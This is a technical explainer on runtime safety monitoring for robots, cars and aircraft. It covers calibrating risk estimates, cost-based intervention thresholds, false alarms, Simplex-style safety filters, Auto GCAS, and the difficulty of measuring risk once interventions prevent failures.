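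The predicted risk was below the observed rate in all 12 combinations of crowd and settings. In the densest crowd it was too low by a factor of 2.5 to more than 100, even with the settings meant to exaggerate the uncertainty. Part of the gap may arise because the planner and the test cover different areas. According to the published formulas, the planner adds up the risk over a square 0.8 m wide, but the test counts any pedestrian within 0.8 m of the robot, a circle with about three times the area. The averages also leave out the runs in which the robot did not reach its goal.

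The Brier scores in the densest crowd were low, from 0.035 to 0.053, but always predicting the average rate of close approaches would have scored between 0.039 and 0.050. The planner did slightly worse than that when the pedestrian uncertainty was too small. The logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy used earlier to train networks, shows the problem much more clearly because it heavily penalizes a very low estimate just before a collision. It was 1.04 with both uncertainties too small and 0.13 in the best case.

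Engineers can check the input uncertainties separately, before the planner uses them. Serfling and colleagues divided each squared position error by the variance the software had reported. For a single coordinate, the average should be 1. If the software reports a standard deviation of 0.1 m but the errors are typically 0.3 m, the average is 9. This check requires the true position, so it is mainly suited to tests.

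### Checking the camera's measurements

During operation, a system can sometimes check its measurements against each other. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, do this for an aircraft that uses a camera to work out its position relative to a runway. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. The check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal:

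1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to the more uncertain ones.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear in an image taken from there.
3. Divide each remaining difference by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the measurement if the total is too large to be due to chance.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two pieces of information for the check. Divide each residual by its standard deviation, and let the total be the sum of their squares. If the standard deviations are right, this total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time.

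In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fits both that end and the correctly placed near end, so the total was large. Valentin and colleagues then added an error of this size to all their validation images, and the resulting totals were clearly separate from the normal ones.

The check also depends on accurate standard deviations. It can reject good measurements if the standard deviations are too small, or accept bad ones if they are too large. For example, a leftover difference of 5 pixels adds 25 to the total with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, but only 4 with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. The network's standard deviations were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, an interval meant to contain 95% of the errors would contain about 90%.

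The network was checked on images split at random from its training set, so the test images may have shown runways that were also in the images used for training. Its accuracy and calibration could therefore be worse on a new runway than they were in this check.

The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. If the network shifts all four corners in a way that matches a different aircraft position, the fit is perfect and the total is zero, however wrong the position is. This could happen if the network mistook a parallel taxiway of similar shape for the runway. Detecting such an error requires a measurement that does not come from the same image, such as a satellite navigation fix.

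## Deciding when and how to intervene

A monitor's risk estimate makes a system safer only if it changes what the system does. Engineers therefore have to decide how high the risk must be before the system intervenes, and how it should intervene. The system also has to act early enough for the chosen response to work.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit, mostly in lost time, and a failure costs 500. Stopping prevents 80% of the failures that would otherwise happen. If the risk is p, the expected costs are

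- Continue: 500p
- Stop: 1 + 0.2 · 500p = 1 + 100p

This charges 1 for every stop, including the necessary ones, but at low risks nearly all stops are needless, so the difference is tiny. The two costs are equal at p = 1/400 = 0.0025, and above that risk it is cheaper to stop. In general,

threshold = cost of stopping / (fraction of failures prevented × cost of a failure)

The table applies this to the gap example over three steps.

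| Gap | Risk | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.362 | 181 | 37.2 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 40 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vehicle should stop at gaps 1, 2 and 3. These are the same gaps that a reachable set cannot certify as safe, so the worst-case method is not too cautious at these costs, even though 99.2% of runs from gap 3 are safe. If the cost of a failure were only 100, the threshold would be 0.0125 and the vehicle should continue at gap 3.

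The calculation compares stopping now with never stopping, but the vehicle can also wait and decide again. From gap 3, it could continue for one step and stop only if the gap has shrunk to 2, which happens with probability 0.2. The risk of failure over the remaining two steps is then 0.04, giving an expected failure cost of 20 without a stop, so stopping at that point costs 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5. The average cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 1.8 for stopping at once. This assumes that a later stop still prevents 80% of failures. If it prevents less than 60%, waiting costs more than stopping at once.

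A milder response can have a lower threshold. Suppose slowing down costs 0.05 and prevents 40% of failures. Slowing down is then worthwhile when the risk is above 0.00025, and stopping is better when it is above 0.00475.

Sometimes a robot can also reduce the risk by gathering more information. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulate two robot arms that pass a box between them without knowing its weight or how slippery it is. If the plan looks too risky, the robot can fall back to a safe action, or it can first make a careful probing movement and recalculate the risk. Probing helps only when the risk comes from uncertainty about the present state, so it is useful to know how much of the estimated risk comes from that uncertainty.

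The threshold also determines how precise the estimate has to be. By the 3/N rule, a monitor that relies on sampling needs about 1,200 rollouts without a failure before it can put the risk below 0.0025 with 95% confidence. The assumption that a failure is 500 times as bad as a needless stop is a judgement, and it is less precise than these figures. The two harms may also fall on different people, since a needless stop delays the passengers while a failure may injure a pedestrian.

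### False alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce too many false alarms when a monitor makes decisions frequently. At 10 decisions a second, a monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate gives 360 false alarms an hour.

Most of the alarms will also be false. Suppose one decision in 10,000 falls in a dangerous window, meaning that a failure will follow unless the system intervenes, and the monitor catches 99% of these. Among a million decisions, there are

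- 100 dangerous windows, of which the monitor catches 99
- 999,900 safe windows, of which 1% (9,999) set off an alarm

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, or about 1%. The cost rule would still justify stopping for every alarm, because a 1% risk is four times the threshold of 0.0025. But a car with one dangerous window in 10,000 would have several an hour, too many for a car on the road. If only one window in 10 million is dangerous, about one alarm in 100,000 is true. The risk after an alarm is then far below the threshold, so stopping is not worthwhile. For stopping to be worthwhile, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.004%, or 1.4 false alarms an hour.

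A calibrated probability accounts for how rare failures are, so engineers can compare it directly with the cost threshold. They can't do this with the raw score of a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and failed runs.

### Waiting for a second alarm

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the system acts. If each decision has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. At 36,000 decisions an hour, that is about one false intervention every 28 hours.

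But false alarms are rarely independent. A reflection that interferes with a camera may last half a second, which spans five decisions. If all 360 false alarms came in bursts of five, there would be 72 bursts an hour, and a rule that requires three alarms in a row would trigger an intervention for every burst.

The rule also delays every correct response. The third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and at 15 m/s the car travels 3 m in that time. Engineers can avoid this delay when the risk is very high, such as 10%, by having the system respond at once.

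If the risk moves back and forth between 0.002 and 0.003, a car with a single threshold of 0.0025 will brake and release the brakes repeatedly. Engineers prevent this by using separate thresholds, for instance starting the intervention at 0.0025 and ending it only when the risk falls below 0.001. Suppose the risk peaks at 0.004 and then halves every second. It drops below 0.0025 after 0.7 seconds and below 0.001 after 2 seconds, so the lower threshold prolongs the intervention by 1.3 seconds. Prolonging an intervention usually slows the trip without reducing safety, whereas starting one late uses up stopping distance.

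### The Simplex architecture

The most common way to build an intervention into a system is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- a nominal controller, which does the task and may be too complex to verify
- a backup controller, which is simpler and brings the system to a safe condition
- a switch, which decides which of the two is in charge

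Engineers have to verify only the backup controller and the switch. The nominal controller can be a neural network that changes every week.

In aviation, this arrangement is a form of run-time assurance. The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems that contain complex functions, calls for a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions to bound the complex function. The complex function does not have to meet the level of assurance that the hazard requires, because these other parts must meet it.

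The switch must act while the backup controller can still succeed. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 30 m to stop, including half a second of delay. Suppose its monitor checks the distance to a parked lorry every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 1.5 m. At 31 m, the car can still stop, but if the switch leaves the nominal controller in charge until the next check, at 29.5 m, the car will hit the lorry at about 2 m/s. The switch therefore has to test whether the backup will still work at the next check, so it must act at 31.5 m or earlier. With the three-alarm rule, the first alarm has to come by 34.5 m.

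A threshold on risk does not guarantee this. In the version of the gap example where the brakes take one step to work, braking at gap 2 prevents every collision. At gap 1, the gap may close during the delay, so braking lowers the risk only from 0.362 to 0.2. A vehicle with a risk threshold of 0.1 would not brake until gap 1, one step too late. With a threshold of 0.0025, it would brake at gap 3, with a step to spare. It is safest to intervene when either the risk is above the threshold or the backup might no longer work at the next decision.

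### Acting one step earlier

Many filters switch to the backup controller at the edge of the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure may be unavoidable. The theory behind them assumes the switch can happen at any instant. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) tests the case where a robot updates its commands only at intervals, so it can be outside the tube at one update and inside it at the next.

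The proposed solution treats the tube itself as the unsafe set and computes every state from which the robot could enter it before the next update, assuming that the nominal controller takes the worst possible actions until then. For the car and the lorry, with no brake delay, the edge of the tube is at 22.5 m. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, it covers 1.5 m and then needs 23.1 m to stop because it is going faster. The expanded boundary is therefore at 24.6 m.

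In the simulations, a robot moved at 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles. Borquez chose a nominal controller that ignored the obstacles, so that safety depended on the filter. The table shows how many of 100 runs were safe with each boundary.

| Time between updates | Edge of the tube | Expanded boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

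The improvement is large, but between 14 and 33 runs in every 100 still failed. The paper includes a proof that the expanded boundary guarantees safety. The proof shows that the switch comes before the robot enters the tube, then assumes that the backup controller can keep the robot out. That assumption holds only if the backup controller can also change its commands at any instant, and Borquez acknowledges this mismatch. The worst result came with the shortest interval, probably because the expanded boundary then adds the least margin. Errors in the computed tube may also have contributed, because at an interval of 0.1 seconds the robot moves about 3 cm between updates, not much more than the grid's 2 cm spacing.

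The collisions were shallow. In the failed runs, the robot entered an obstacle's safety zone by a median of 16 to 46 mm with the original boundary and 6 to 16 mm with the expanded one. A slightly larger margin might therefore prevent many of the remaining failures, but engineers would have to find its size by testing.

### Correcting, switching and checking ahead

A safety filter does not have to replace the nominal controller's command completely. Filters based on control barrier functions make the smallest change that keeps the system safe. They measure a safety margin h and limit how fast it can shrink, for instance by requiring

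h at the next step ≥ (1 − α) · h now

With α = 0.2 and a margin of 10 m, the next margin must be at least 8 m. If the nominal command would reduce the margin to 7 m, the filter finds the command closest to the nominal one that leaves at least 8 m. The correction is small at first and grows as the margin shrinks.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares one filter of this kind with two that switch completely. All three rely on a backup manoeuvre that ends in a place where the system can stay safe indefinitely:

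- Backup CBF simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state, takes the smallest margin along the way as h, and corrects the nominal command as little as possible.
- Model predictive shielding simulates the nominal controller for one update interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the whole path is safe, the nominal controller continues. Otherwise the backup takes over.
- Gatekeeper runs the same check for many possible switching times and chooses the latest one that is safe.

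In any state where model predictive shielding does not override the nominal controller, gatekeeper doesn't either, because gatekeeper's list of switching times includes the only one that shielding tests.

In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to hide in a pocket in the wall. In another, a car drove along an empty motorway lane with a slower vehicle in the next lane, and its backup manoeuvre was to change to a lane further over. The table gives averages over five trials.

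| Filter | Hallway: nominal command unchanged | Hallway: reached the goal | Motorway: nominal command unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot retreated safely to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, but it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and left when the filter found a later time at which the robot could still switch safely to the backup. On the motorway, the first two filters made the car change lanes for no reason.

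These percentages warrant some caution. Even a tiny correction counts as a change, which puts Backup CBF at a disadvantage. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop gatekeeper. Gatekeeper's advantage depends on looking far ahead, which in the hallway meant up to 10 seconds under the nominal controller, with an obstacle whose movement the filter could predict. With a short search, it behaves almost like model predictive shielding. In a street full of pedestrians, a 10-second prediction would be very unreliable.

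Checking more switching times also takes longer. In the hallway, gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per decision when it checked them one after another, but only 1.3 milliseconds when it checked them in parallel, as long as model predictive shielding took.

### Switching on a sampled risk

The basic version of gatekeeper assumes that the prediction is right. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee et al., 2026) replaces gatekeeper's yes-or-no check with an estimate of risk. For each possible switching time, the paper's filter simulates many random futures (1,000 in most of the tests) and uses the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. It then chooses the latest switching time whose limit is below a set tolerance. The filter also counts near misses as failures to allow for errors in the assumed noise.

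The experiment varied the tolerance for a simulated vehicle that had to pass two obstacles and could not stop. Its backup manoeuvre was to slow down, turn away and circle. Each row covers 25 starting positions.

| Tolerated risk | Safe runs | Time to the goal | Time under the backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | Never reached | 100% |
| 5% | 88% | 7.5 s | 22% |
| 10% | 80% | 7.4 s | 26% |
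| 50% | 12% | 6.5 s | 32% |

At a tolerance of 1%, the vehicle circled for the whole run. The published settings suggest that the cause was too few rollouts rather than extreme caution. The filter reserves half the tolerance for failures that happen after the vehicle starts circling, which leaves about 0.5%. With 50 switching times to compare and 99% confidence, even 1,000 rollouts without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.85% on the probability of failure, so no switching time could pass, however safe it was. Some could have passed with at least 1,700 rollouts.

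In the other rows, the share of unsafe runs was higher than the tolerated risk. For example, 5 of 25 runs (20%) were unsafe at a tolerance of 10%. The sample is small, but a higher share is also expected because the guarantee covers each decision separately. A run contains many decisions, so its total risk can be much higher. Cherenson and colleagues note that engineers can guarantee a whole run by tightening the limits over time, though this leads to more interventions.

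The filter still did much better than methods that ignored the uncertainty. In a test with a larger allowance for noise errors, 96% of its runs were safe, compared with 16% for the original gatekeeper. In simulations of an F-16 flying low through a canyon, the filter raised the share of safe flights from 40% to 88% and reduced the average speed only from 200 to 194 m/s. The backup manoeuvre was a climb that the researchers designed by hand and did not formally verify.

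### Sharing control with a driver

An abrupt intervention may confuse a human driver. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two filters on 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. One, a last-resort filter, took over completely at the edge of the safe set. The other limited how fast the safety margin could shrink and changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs as little as possible. Both used the same neural network to judge safety, so they differed only in how they intervened.

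Each person drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of the filters or with none, then five more minutes without help. The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's inputs less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers with the smooth filter reported more control, a smoother ride and greater satisfaction. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure, when used alone, of how intrusive it is.

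Drivers with the smooth filter left the track significantly less often than those without help. They also had fewer failures than drivers with the last-resort filter, but the difference was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter is at least as robust. This is plausible, but with 29 drivers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with other cars. The researchers had not trained the network to account for worst-case behavior by opponents, because such a filter would prevent drivers from driving side by side and make overtaking impossible.

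They also warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skills. If a filter prevents 80% of failures, drivers would have to get into five times as many dangerous situations to cancel the benefit. A smaller increase would still lead to more failures than before if the filter were switched off.

### Ground collisions in fighter aircraft

The best field evidence for automatic intervention comes from fighter aircraft. Tight turns can make a pilot lose consciousness or become disoriented, and the undamaged aircraft can then fly into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and estimates that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of them.

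Auto GCAS is close to a Simplex design, with the pilot as the nominal controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted trajectory with a profile of the terrain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot takes over the instant the trajectory touches the profile, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The Air Combat Command says the system must activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, so it has to act late.

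SOFREP, a military news site, reconstructs one recovery. A student's F-16 was diving through 10,800 feet at 613 knots when the instructor called for the student to recover. Less than two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS began to pull up. At that rate of descent, the aircraft would have hit the ground within nine seconds.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon equip its F-16s with Auto GCAS, an American system that prevents collisions with the ground. It quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, who credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS since 2014. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will soon install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

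These figures count only successes, so they cannot give a false-alarm rate or a detection rate without the number of needless activations and the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The successes are also open to dispute, because nobody can check what the pilots would have done in the remaining seconds if the system had not intervened. For the F-22, which has a different version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 case definite.

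Still, a pilot unconscious in a steep dive is very unlikely to recover in time, so at least some of the saves are convincing. Popular Science describes two such cases over Nevada in 2020.

The problem also suits this kind of system unusually well. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and climbing is almost always a safe response. Pilots rarely have a reason to keep flying toward the ground until the last moment, so a system that waits until then rarely intervenes needlessly. A car in traffic has none of these advantages. Even so, a member of the development team warned in an Air Force Research Laboratory article that pilots must not use the system "as a crutch" and should fly as if it were not there.

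### When the response is dangerous

A robotaxi's usual fallback is to stop, either in its lane or at the side of the road. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, but staying still would have been much safer here.

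Engineers can account for the danger of stopping when they set the threshold. Suppose a stop on a motorway has a 1% chance of causing a rear-end collision that also costs 500. This raises the cost of stopping from 1 to 6, and the threshold from 0.0025 to 0.015. At a risk of 0.008, as at gap 3, the car should then continue or slow down gently. The original threshold still applies on an empty side street, so a single threshold for all roads will be wrong on some of them.

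The backup is also of little use if the monitor misses the same hazards as the nominal controller. If both use the same camera and glare blinds it, they will miss the same obstacle. The monitor needs a sensor that glare does not affect, such as radar, because a second computer or a better algorithm would not solve the problem.

A robot can become deadlocked even when each intervention is justified, so deadlock needs a separate remedy. The robot can count how often it has retreated without making progress and, after a few attempts, choose another route or call a person. Raising the risk threshold until the robot moves is dangerous, because the threshold would then depend on how long the robot had waited rather than on how bad a collision would be.

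### Interventions that hide failures

A successful intervention removes the evidence that it was necessary. Suppose a monitor reports a 10% risk in 1,000 runs and the system intervenes each time. If the estimates are right and the intervention prevents 80% of failures, 20 runs fail. The same 20 failures would occur if the true risk were 4% and the intervention prevented only half of them. The log gives only the product

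failure rate = risk × (1 − fraction prevented)

so engineers can't work out either number from it alone.

Calibration tests avoid this by running the monitor with its alarm disconnected. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a public road it would mean ignoring warnings that might be right. Engineers can instead start from the state recorded at each intervention and simulate what the nominal controller would have done next. The result depends on the simulator, and the disagreement over the F-22 shows how uncertain such judgements can be even with a detailed record of a single flight.

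They can also withhold some interventions at random and compare the outcomes. At the cost threshold, stopping and continuing have the same expected cost, so withholding an intervention adds no cost on average. But at a risk of 0.0025, measuring the risk to within 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 40,000 withheld interventions. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that occasionally drops a box, but for a car it would mean allowing about 100 collisions, 80 of which the intervention would have prevented.
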